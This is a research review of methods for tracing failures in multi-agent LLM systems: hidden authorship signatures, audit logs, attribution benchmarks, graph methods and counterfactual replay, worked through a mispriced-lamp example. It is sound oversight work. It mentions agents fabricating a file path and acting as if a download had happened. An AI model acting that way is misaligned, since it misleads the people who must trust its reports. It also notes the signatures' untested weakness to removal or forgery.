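*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, a method for cases where the logs are gone and only a report written by several agents remains. The method hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing. Before the model picks each token, the software uses that agent's own secret key and the preceding text to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. An auditor who has the keys can then test for the pattern, which readers can't see.

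The auditor gives every token a score for each agent, *x*ⱼ(*a*), which measures how well token *j* fits agent *a*'s key. A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × [*x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊ᵥᵥ₋₁(*a*)]

The average is positive for the right key and stays near zero for the wrong one. A lasting change in which agent leads, and by how much, suggests that another agent took over the writing.

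In tests with four to six agents, all using a small Llama model, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, which had only the text, assigned 19 to 32 percent correctly. Two older signature methods reached 74 to 84 percent, so much of the benefit comes from having a signature at all. The new method was considerably better at recovering the order in which agents followed each other. The signatures made no significant difference to accuracy on two sets of 100 maths problems, though samples of that size could miss a small loss.

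Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help explain failures. A language model read transcripts of failed tasks and tried to identify the agent at fault. Depending on how it read them, it was right 35 to 54 percent of the time with the agents' names and 0 to 4 percent without them. With names recovered from the signatures, it was right 22 to 24 percent of the time. It found the exact step only 4 to 15 percent of the time.

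Altering the text weakens the signature. Translating it into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by 5.3 percent, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unsigned text reduced it by 5.6 percent. The auditor knew where each agent's writing began and ended in these tests, so accuracy could fall further in practice. The method assumes all the agents' operators cooperate, and the researchers didn't test it against anyone trying to remove or forge a signature.

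Short outputs are also a problem because the method worked best with windows of 64 tokens, and "$6.00" is only a few tokens long. A company that rents its model may also be unable to adjust the token probabilities. Even when the method works, the signatures show which agent wrote each passage, but not what that agent had read or whether it affected the others.

### What logging costs

Logging usually adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds to write each event with all their protections, compared with 20 microseconds for a plain log. Sealing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, including the signature for the blockchain, but software can do this in the background. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes a fuller system called Aegis, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs and then writes a signed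 record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. It also wrongly flagged about 6 of 500 harmless calls, which could bother a busy retailer more than the delay.

Storage depends mostly on whether the firm saves the full text. Suppose the retailer's agent updates 10,000 prices a day, with three model calls and two tool calls for each. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler's team measured, the basic records take

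10,000 × 5 × 512 bytes ≈ 26 megabytes a day, or about 9 gigabytes a year.

If each model call has an input of 8,000 tokens, at roughly 4 bytes per token, the inputs take

10,000 × 3 × 32,000 bytes = 960 megabytes a day, or about 350 gigabytes a year.

That is nearly 40 times as much, but it still fits on one ordinary disk. If 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens are instructions and stock data that stay the same all day, the retailer can save them once and refer to them by hash, which cuts the total to about 44 gigabytes a year.

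Long tasks benefit even more. On each turn, an agent usually sends the model everything that came before plus something new. If every turn adds *a* tokens, then saving the full input on all *n* turns takes *an*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while saving only the additions takes *an*. For 200 turns of 1,000 tokens each, that is 20.1 million tokens compared with 200,000, or about 80 megabytes compared with 0.8. Saving only the additions works as long as the software also records each time it shortens or removes earlier text.

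Keeping a second log takes more storage. Dai and colleagues needed at least 1.08 times the size of the original logs for theirs, and in practice used 2.78 times, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The cost of copying hashes to a blockchain depends heavily on the network. Bindschaedler's team estimated that, with one hash for every 100 events, logging 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

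Protecting privacy and trade secrets is harder than storing the logs. A full record of the pricing agent's input contains the supplier's unit costs, and a customer-service agent's log would contain customers' messages. Replacing the text with hashes doesn't always hide it. Anyone who has the plain hash of a price could hash all 10,000 prices from $0.01 to $100.00 and look for the match.

Encryption gives a firm better control over what it discloses. In Bindschaedler's design, every event has its own key, so a firm can let an auditor read three events without revealing the other thousand. However, the keys for each batch come from one batch key, so a court that obtained it could read the whole batch.

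Firms can also delete private text without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from hashes of the text, so it can erase the encrypted text after a set period. Whether this satisfies privacy law depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveals. After the deletion, the retailer could still prove that its agent published a price on Tuesday at 09:20, but it could no longer tell from its own log what the agent had read.

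## How well can the cause of a failure be found by reading the logs?

Once the three firms have combined their records, somebody has to read them and decide what caused the $6.00 lamp. Those records would fit on a page, but logs from larger teams of agents can run past 100 steps, most of them harmless. Researchers who studied failed runs spent 20 to 30 minutes on each one. Companies would like a language model to do this work.

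It helps to know what usually goes wrong. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which dates from 2025, lists 14 types of failure in three categories. According to Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, the categories follow the stages of design, coordination and verification. MAST's developers worked from traces of runs that had not achieved their task. Three annotators labelled the same 15 traces independently, and their agreement was 0.88 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

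κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

So they disagreed 12 percent as often as they would have by chance. But they were naming a type of failure, which is easier than finding where a run went wrong. The skipped price check would count as a verification failure, but that label doesn't show whether the missing check or the supplier's file caused the loss.

Barke's team sorted 170 failed runs into nine types of failure that they defined themselves. In three of their four groups of runs, about a third of the failures began when an agent misread a tool's output. In the fourth, a set of retail customer-service tasks, the most common cause was incomplete information about what the user wanted, which is hard to blame on any agent.

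### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark (a set of test cases with agreed answers) for this problem. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems that failed to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files. Those logs run from 5 to 130 steps.

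For each log, the model has to name the agent and the step responsible. The correct answer is the decisive error, the earliest mistake for which

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0,

where τ is the recorded run, τ′ is the same run with that mistake corrected, and *Z* is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

Three experts chose the answers by reading the logs, without rerunning the tasks. Each labelled a third of the logs and marked the labels they doubted, which made up 15 to 30 percent of each expert's total. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The process took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

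Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. It could read the whole log at once, or go through it one step at a time and stop at the first step that looked wrong. In the third method, a binary search, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remained. These are the average scores over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

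| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5 and 14.2 percent figures come from different methods, though people often quote them together. The best method for finding the right step scored less than three percentage points above random guessing, and reading the whole log at once scored below guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found the right step close to 0 percent of the time.

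Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent acted several times, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that on the long logs, many of a small model's step predictions were more than 30 steps away from the correct one.

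Although the three methods were often wrong about individual failures, they all correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, but it wouldn't help the retailer explain a particular failure.

### Scores since 2025

Those numbers are now far out of date, mainly because the models have improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), Bakish, Dudai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the whole log at once, without the correct answer. It found the right step in 46.4 percent of the short logs and 22.4 percent of the long ones. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o had scored 13.5 and 3.5 percent.

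Of the methods they compared, their own worked best. With it, Opus 5 named the right step in 55.2 percent of the short logs and 29.3 percent of the long ones. Overall, it was right on 86 of 183 logs, less than half (a content filter blocked one other log). It named the right agent in 71.2 percent of short logs and 63.8 percent of long ones. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported that modelling how errors spread from step to step gave better step accuracy than every other method it compared, on both short and long logs.

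Small differences between these scores mean little. The previous best score on the short logs was 51.6 percent, and the improvement to 55.2 percent amounts to four more right answers. With 125 logs, the standard error of each score is about 4.5 percentage points.

Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the right step in 84 percent of the short logs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in a log of 10 steps, a guess in the middle is within three steps of most of the others. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out for this reason when they measured near misses. On the long logs, GPT-4o had come within five steps 43.1 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once.

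### What later benchmarks changed

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If the retailer's log contained only "Publish desk lamp at $6.00", nobody could tell whether the pricing agent had misread $40.00 or correctly read $4.00. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases.

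Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the full input to each step, which they captured by intercepting calls to the model. It also includes metadata, such as the task, the agents' instructions and the design of the system. They gave a log-reading agent different parts of the record for the same failures:

| What the agent could read | Right agent | Right step |
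|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76 percent gain in step accuracy relative to the low score for outputs alone, or 13 percentage points. Metadata added little without the inputs, perhaps because an agent's instructions are most useful to a reader who can also see what the agent was responding to. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores would probably be higher now, but the gap is a good reason to save the full text of every input.

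Early mistakes were still hard to find with fuller logs. In Magentic-One, the reader located the failing step 52 percent of the time when it fell in the last third of the run, 19 percent in the middle third and 8 percent in the first. A bad plan at step 3 may look reasonable until a search fails at step 30, and by then the log contains a much more obvious error to blame.

Barke and colleagues redefined the correct answer as the earliest failure from which the agents did not recover. In one log that also appears in Who&When, the older label marked a failed attempt to use a web browser. But the orchestrator recovered from that by switching to another agent. The failure they did not recover from came later, when an agent made up a file path.

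Zhang's definition permits such labels because it constructs the corrected run by fixing one mistake and then making all later steps correct too. Any later error therefore disappears along with the earlier one, so a mistake that did no lasting harm can pass the test.

To find the failure, Barke and colleagues' AgentRx writes rules based on the tools' specifications, any company policy and the log itself. It then checks each step against the rules and gives a language model the list of violations with the evidence. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule to count the options in the tool's reply, and the count was different. A rule like "compare each new price with last week's" could expose the retailer's skipped check.

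With GPT-5 reading the logs, these checks raised step accuracy from 29.9 to 42.7 percent on the retail tasks and from 32.6 to 36.4 percent on Magentic-One. They made little difference on a system for diagnosing cloud outages (82.5 compared with 80.2 percent), but those logs had a median of only three steps. The violations could also mislead the model reading the log. In one run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, which was a real problem but came after the orchestrator's mistake.

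Other researchers have built a much larger test by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took runs that had succeeded, inserted one error, and kept only the cases where the run then failed. The labels therefore don't depend on an annotator's opinion about what would have happened without the error. But inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, and metadata in the records can reveal where the errors were inserted. *BLADE* (2026) removes such metadata before testing a method on both natural and inserted failures.

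### How graph methods read a log

A log lists steps in the order they happened, and a reader can easily blame the step where the failure became visible. Graph methods first work out which steps depended on which, then follow those links back from the failure.

CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, uses a language model for every stage:

1. It divides the log into subtasks, with two solved examples of similar tasks as a guide, and checks that the division fits the log.
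2. In each subtask, it summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and got back.
3. It links subtasks, agents and steps, and notes which data each step took from an earlier one.
4. For each subtask, it writes down the goal, the conditions the subtask depends on, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. It uses these to pick out suspect subtasks, working back from the end, then suspect agents within them, then suspect steps.
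5. It screens the suspects. A step that turned good inputs into a bad output is a cause. If the inputs were already bad, CHIEF follows them back to where they first went wrong. It drops any error that the agents later corrected.

CHIEF has a special rule for loops. If a planning agent keeps issuing the same command despite repeated errors, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner. If the planner tries sensible alternatives and the agent carrying them out keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent.

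Most of the benefit comes from the last two stages rather than the graph. On the short logs, with the correct answer available, a model that read the whole log at once found the right step 13.5 percent of the time. Adding the graph raised this to 24.6 percent, and adding the last two stages raised it to 52.0 percent. On the long logs, adding only the graph reduced how often the model named the right agent from 50.0 to 37.9 percent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too much dense detail.

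Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, avoids language models altogether. An ordinary program links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages sent to messages received, and data produced to data used. From the step where the error appeared, it follows the links backwards to collect candidates, and gives each one a score:

score = 0.70*P* + 0.20*S* + 0.05*C* + 0.03*F* + 0.02*E*

*P* depends on the step's position in the run and its distance from the error, *S* depends on how many other steps connect to it, and *C* depends on words such as "error" or "maybe". *F* depends on handovers between agents, and *E* depends on how confident the agent sounded. The program takes 0.12 seconds per log and does not need to understand the text.

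In adaptive influence graphs, a method from Bakish and colleagues, the model chooses how to draw each graph. One agent reads the log and groups its steps into actions. It links two actions only if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected with the failure. Each link records what was passed on and what went wrong as a result. A second model checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds. Another agent then starts from a suspicious action and works backwards, moving the blame to an earlier action only if the original log confirms the link.

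In the lamp case, such a graph would link the stock agent's file to the pricing agent's decision, with a note that the $4.00 cost had produced a $6.00 price. It would probably have no link for the skipped check, because a check that never ran passed on no data. CHIEF is more likely to detect the omission, since its criteria for the pricing subtask could include the check, but it would probably still trace the bad input upstream and attribute the failure to the supplier's agent.

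The table compares each method with a model that read the plain log in the same study. None of the models was given the correct answer in the Who&When tests.

| Method | Test failures | Right step | Right step from the plain log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | Who&When, short logs | 45.6% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, long logs | 29.3% | 5.2% |
| Adaptive influence graphs | Who&When, short logs | 55.2% | 46.4% |
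| Adaptive influence graphs | Who&When, long logs | 29.3% | 22.4% |
| AgentTrace | 550 synthetic runs | 94.9% | 68.5% |

AgentTrace's 94.9 percent isn't comparable with the other scores. Wang generated its test runs from templates, giving each one 8 to 15 actions and one bug, and put 60 percent of the bugs at step 2 or 3. Position alone was enough to find 87.3 percent of the bugs. AgentTrace also found 92.7 percent of the bugs at step 7 or later, so it didn't just pick an early step, but the templates may have made the distance between bug and error easy to predict.

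Wang argues that early decisions shape everything after them. TraceElephant partly supports this. Failures began mostly in the early steps of its two hand-built systems, but they began throughout the runs of its algorithm-assembled teams. A method that relies heavily on a step's position would have to learn a new pattern for each kind of system.

CHIEF's large advantage over plain reading has mostly disappeared as models have improved. When Bakish and colleagues ran its published code with Opus 5, it found the right step in 45.2 percent of the short logs and 19.0 percent of the long ones. Opus 5 did slightly better on both when it read the plain log without CHIEF. CHIEF's developers had used DeepSeek-V3.2 and warned that their prompts might not suit every model, so this result doesn't prove that the graph is useless to a stronger model. When a published score comes from a new method run on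 a new model, readers can't tell which of the two helped.

Bakish and colleagues compared methods while keeping the model fixed. With Opus 5 on the short logs, step accuracy was 46.4 percent for the plain log, 48.8 percent when they grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, 52.0 percent with a simple influence graph, and 55.2 percent with the full method. With Claude Sonnet 4, grouping the steps accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 percent without adding any information. About three quarters of Sonnet 4's wrong answers from the plain log identified the right agent, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding the exact step.

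The graph was most useful for late failures, raising Sonnet 4's accuracy from 10.8 to 40.5 percent on those at step 5 or later. In 98 percent of cases, the model went back to the original log before answering.

Some published scores also depend on extra information or computation. FAMAS, which reruns each failed task many times and compares the runs, found the right step in 41.4 percent of the long logs, more than any method above. But it was given the task's correct answer, and according to Wang and colleagues it used nearly eight times as many tokens as CHIEF. Having the correct answer usually helps, but adaptive influence graphs scored 52.0 percent on the short logs with it and 55.2 percent without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

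### More than one culprit

A failure can have more than one responsible step, but nearly all these scores are calculated on the assumption that it has only one. The lamp would not have sold at a loss if the supplier's agent had written the right cost, or if the retailer's agent had run its price check, so both mistakes pass Zhang's test for a decisive error.

Of the two errors, Who&When selects the supplier's because it came first. Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest decisive error as the principal cause of the failure, but they also describe annotators as selecting the most severe mistakes, which may come at a different step.

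Chen and colleagues would instead blame the pricing agent. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blame that agent, because the run could still have succeeded until then. A method that traces bad data back to its source would therefore be scored right on the lamp example in one benchmark and wrong in the other, for the same reasoning about the same log.

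Other failures have no decisive error. Suppose the retailer has no price check, and its own instructions also wrongly list the lamp at a clearance price of $6.00. Correcting only the supplier's file or only the instructions would not prevent the failure, because the other error would remain. A benchmark that requires one answer would still have to label one of them as decisive.

Failures with more than one plausible cause are probably common. Barke and colleagues counted 295 separate failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, an average of nearly seven per run, and 68 percent of the runs had at least two. Even in AgentTrace's synthetic runs, each with a single planted bug, 12 of the 28 wrong answers involved several plausible causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure for this reason. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some cases in Who&When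 Pro have more than one acceptable answer, although each began with a single inserted error.

Human readers also disagree. Before Chen's annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form as kappa. A score of 0.64 means they disagreed about the step 36 percent as often as expected by chance. Discussion gave every case a single final label, but a model could still be marked wrong for choosing an answer that an expert had originally preferred.

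*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several defensible answers. It attributes the poor performance of language models in earlier reports largely to test design. In the lamp case, for example, a model that blamed the pricing agent would score zero on Who&When, even though that answer is sensible. Missing inputs also held the models back. But accepting more answers also makes it easier to guess correctly, so these scores need to be compared with random guessing under the same rules. The older models clearly had weaknesses of their own too, since Opus 5 more than tripled GPT-4o's step accuracy on an unchanged test.

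Researchers can also judge a diagnosis by acting on it and counting the failures that remain. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* with a tool called STRACE. It maps the dependencies in an agent's source code, follows them back from the visible error and rewrites the instructions of the component it identifies as the cause. On a set of tasks that involve proving software correct, the agent's success rate rose from 42.5 to 58.5 percent with STRACE and to 47.2 percent with a competing method for improving instructions. STRACE also selects which failures to learn from, so better diagnosis may not explain the whole difference.

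A test like this doesn't require deciding which of two mistakes was the real cause. The retailer can't rewrite the supplier's agent, but it can set its own software to publish only prices that have passed the check.

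## Can rerunning a system with one step changed prove the cause?

The logs leave the retailer with two suspects for the $6.00 lamp, the supplier's file and the skipped price check. To find out whether either made a difference, the retailer can rerun the task with that one thing corrected. This is called counterfactual replay, and it has five steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspect step. For the pricing agent, that means the same model, instructions, stock file and conversation so far.
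2. Change that step and nothing else, for example by replacing $4.00 with $40.00 in the file.
3. Let the agent continue on its own, so that it makes all its later decisions afresh.
4. Repeat this many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.
5. Do the same number of reruns with nothing changed, and compare the failure rates.

Testing whether a step caused the failure also requires rerunning the system without the correction, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. They collected 62 runs on tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. When they restarted these runs from a random step and corrected nothing, 27.7 percent of the reruns succeeded.

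They then had 13 models read each failed run and propose one replacement action. Reruns using proposals from the best model, Grok 4.7, succeeded 55.8 percent of the time, 51.3 percentage points more than unchanged reruns from the same steps. Some proposals made success less likely. In one case, the agent failed all five reruns with a model's proposed correction to a refund, but succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund.

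### Four sets of reruns

In a hypothetical test, the retailer reruns Tuesday's task 20 times under each of four conditions and counts any price below $10 as a failure.

| What the retailer changes | Failures in 20 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0.80 |
| Corrects the stock file | 2 | 0.10 |
| Forces the price check | 3 | 0.15 |
| Both | 1 | 0.05 |

Correcting the file lowers the failure rate by 0.70, and forcing the check lowers it by 0.65. These effects add up to 1.35, more than the starting rate of 0.80, but doing both lowers the rate by only 0.75. Most failures need both a wrong file and a missing check, so either correction alone prevents them, and they count in full toward both effects. Once the retailer has forced the check, correcting the file only lowers the rate from 0.15 to 0.05.

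Twenty runs also leave a lot of room for chance. The 95 percent margin of error on the file's effect is about

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/20 + 0.10 × 0.90/20) ≈ 0.22,

so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.92. (The formula is rough when there are so few failures.) That is enough to conclude that the file mattered, but not that it mattered more than the check, since the two conditions differ by a single failure. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 384 runs per condition.

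### Dividing the effect between two causes

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members in 1953, and researchers now use it to divide a failure among its causes. The Shapley value of a cause is its average contribution over all the orders in which someone could correct the causes. If the retailer corrects the file first, the failure rate falls by 0.70. If it forces the check first, correcting the file then lowers the rate by 0.10. The shares are therefore

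file: (0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.40

check: (0.65 + 0.05)/2 = 0.35

and they add up to the joint effect of 0.75.

Fixing only the file would reduce the failure rate by 0.70, so the file's share of 0.40 doesn't predict what the retailer would gain from that fix. The share doesn't measure blame either, since it would be the same if the supplier had warned everyone that its files were unreliable. It also depends on which causes the retailer lists. If a minimum price in the shop's software would also have stopped the sale, adding the missing minimum price to the list would reduce the shares of the file and the check.

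Each additional cause doubles the number of conditions to test, so ten causes need 1,024 conditions, or 20,480 runs at 20 runs per condition. Shah samples some of the possible orders of the causes instead of trying them all. In a simulated case where a failure required two particular steps to go wrong, this method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a share of about zero. The shares added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulated cases.

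### Two hard cases

Changing one step at a time can miss every cause when either of two errors would have been enough to produce the failure. In the earlier example where the retailer has no price check, the supplier's file and the retailer's own instructions both lead to a price of $6.00, so correcting only one would not change the price. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Pre-emption, where one cause prevents another from acting, can produce the same results. For example, the retailer might keep a faulty backup that the agent opens only when the supplier's file is missing. Deleting the supplier's file would then change the price only if the investigator also corrected the backup. In both cases the failure disappears only after two changes, so Shapley values divide the blame equally. That seems fair in the case of the file and the instructions, but here it would give half the blame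 to a backup that the agent never opened.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. In Halpern's 2015 version, something caused an event if

- both the cause and the event occurred,
- the event would not have occurred if the cause had been different while some chosen set of other facts (possibly none) stayed as they actually were, and
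- no smaller part of the cause would pass the same test.

In the backup file example, the test holds fixed the fact that the agent didn't open the backup. If the investigator deletes the supplier's file and blocks the backup, the agent has no cost to work from and can't arrive at $6.00, so the supplier's file was a cause. The backup was not a cause, because the agent was reading the supplier's file and correcting the backup would have made no difference.

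When two errors were each sufficient to cause the failure, correcting only one would not prevent it, whichever facts are held fixed. The definition therefore treats the two errors together as the cause, and each as part of it. An earlier version by Halpern and Pearl also let the investigator suppose that other facts had been different, so it counted each error as a cause in its own right.

The retailer can run this kind of test by replaying the task with the backup blocked, but it can confirm that the agent never opened the backup on Tuesday only from a log of reads. The result also depends on which change the investigator makes. If the investigator had corrected the supplier's file instead of deleting it, the agent would not have looked for the backup, and a simple replay would have revealed the cause.

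### Finding the step to change

The retailer started with two suspects, but someone investigating a long run may have none. One approach is to go back to each step, let the agent decide again, and see whether the failure rate changes. Shah points out that redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so a harmless step can appear to matter because the agent gets another chance at a later decision it got wrong. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redoing the decision still clearly changes the failure rate. For the lamp, this would probably be the model call that chose the price.

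*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to create training data. The researchers gave a language model a failed run and the correct answer, and had it propose a small correction to each step in turn. After each correction they reran the rest of the task, and labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error. They also damaged single steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent frameworks, on coding, maths and general tasks.

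They then trained a small model to find the decisive error from the log alone, so the finished tool doesn't replay anything. On the Who&When benchmark, without being given the correct answer, the model found the right step in 37.3 percent of the short logs and 20.7 percent of the long ones, up from 5.6 and 3.5 percent before training. It did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, though Claude Opus 5 has since done better on both sets of logs just by reading them.

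Labels made this way will sometimes be wrong, because one lucky rerun is enough to label a step. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on any rerun, testing five harmless steps before the real error will wrongly label one of them 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Canale and Soulis note that AgenTracer doesn't compare its reruns with unchanged ones.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test diagnoses. It splits a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan can fail for its own reason. For each attempt, GPT-4o proposes a cause of the failure and rewrites one of the orchestrator's messages or plans. DoVer then restores the saved state and reruns the task from there three times.

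The reruns succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on two sets of web research tasks and 27.5 percent of the time on an easier set. Ma and colleagues considered a guess confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no progress. Of 234 guesses, they confirmed 49, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. One refuted guess was that the task failed because an agent didn't find a file, but the agent had already opened that file.

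The other 123 guesses were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction. In one case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. A failed rerun like this isn't evidence against the diagnosis, so an investigator has to check that the change took effect.

On maths problems with another framework, 49.0 percent of the reruns succeeded. But the agents had solved about 91 percent of those problems at the first attempt, so some of the failed runs probably failed by chance and would have succeeded on a rerun even without the change. Ma and colleagues don't compare the 49 percent with the success rate of unchanged reruns.

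They also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. A successful repair therefore shows that the outcome could still be changed at that step, but not that the original mistake happened there. For example, telling the pricing agent to compare the lamp's price with last week's would prevent the loss, even though the decimal point moved at the supplier.

### Predicting what replay would find

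Replaying each step of a 50-step run 20 times takes 1,000 reruns. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) instead trains a small program to predict which events would matter most if replayed. The program turns the log into a graph and scores each event on 13 features, such as how many other events connect to it and whether the agents disagreed. It runs in milliseconds and doesn't call a language model.

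On kinds of run that were not in its training data, the program's top five events included, on average, 93 percent of those that replay showed to be most influential. Five events chosen at random included about 45 percent, so the runs can't have contained many events to choose from. Cha and colleagues adapted most of the runs from question-answering, summarising and coding datasets. Their replays always gave the same result for the same change, but replays of real agents don't. On Who&When, a version of the program trained on the benchmark's own labels identified the right step in 36.5 percent of short logs and 24.1 percent of long ones, close to AgenTracer's results.

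The program also has the weaknesses of the replays it learned from. Those replays only removed events, so if a backup file took over when the supplier's file was removed, the supplier would have been wrongly ruled out as a cause. Predictions like this are most useful for deciding which few steps to replay first.

### Making a model repeat itself

Replay is easier to interpret if an unchanged rerun gives the original result. Even at temperature zero, other users' requests can prevent this. A server splits long sums between many processors, and the fastest split depends on how many requests it is handling, so the order in which it adds numbers can change. The order can affect the result because a computer keeps a limited number of digits. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If this difference changes one token, every later token is generated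 from different text.

The fix that Thinking Machines released in September 2025 always splits the sums in the same way. With it, a batch of 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same idea as an option in SGLang, a widely used open-source server program, with an average slowdown of 34 percent. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so answers repeat at higher temperatures too. LMSYS recommends the option mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

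The slowdown can affect everyone who shares the server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the total fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, and goes back if any differ. It never had to go back for more than half of the requests.

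*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes its answer. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with the fixed split and 32.6 with CoRun. The slowdown from making runs repeatable therefore shrank considerably in a year, but it has not disappeared. CoRun's guarantee also holds only for the same model weights, hardware, software and arrangement of processors, so a replay on a newer server might not match the original run.

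Setting a seed may not help customers who rent a model and can't make these changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched.

Even with a perfectly repeatable model, the retailer would have to run the corrected file with many seeds to estimate a failure rate. The model would always give the same price for Tuesday's input and seed, but the corrected file is a new input, and one run on it shows only one of the prices the agent might have set.

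### What nobody can restore

A saved state can look complete and still leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then had a fixed program, with no language model, continue from each. The five restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. When they saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

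An investigator should therefore compare restored copies with the original run, not just with each other. Comparing only the final results would not have revealed the problem, because the program retried each failed call and completed the task the same way every time.

Ordinary logs usually don't contain enough to restore an agent. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the failed runs published with Who&When because those contained only the agents' messages, so they had to rerun the tasks and save the state at every step.

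The retailer also can't save and restore much of the lamp case, including its customers, a competitor's website and the third firm's purchasing agent. It can't safely repeat actions with real effects either, since a rerun that publishes the $6.00 price in the live shop could sell another 500 lamps at a loss. For this reason, Shah's method leaves out real tools with side effects.

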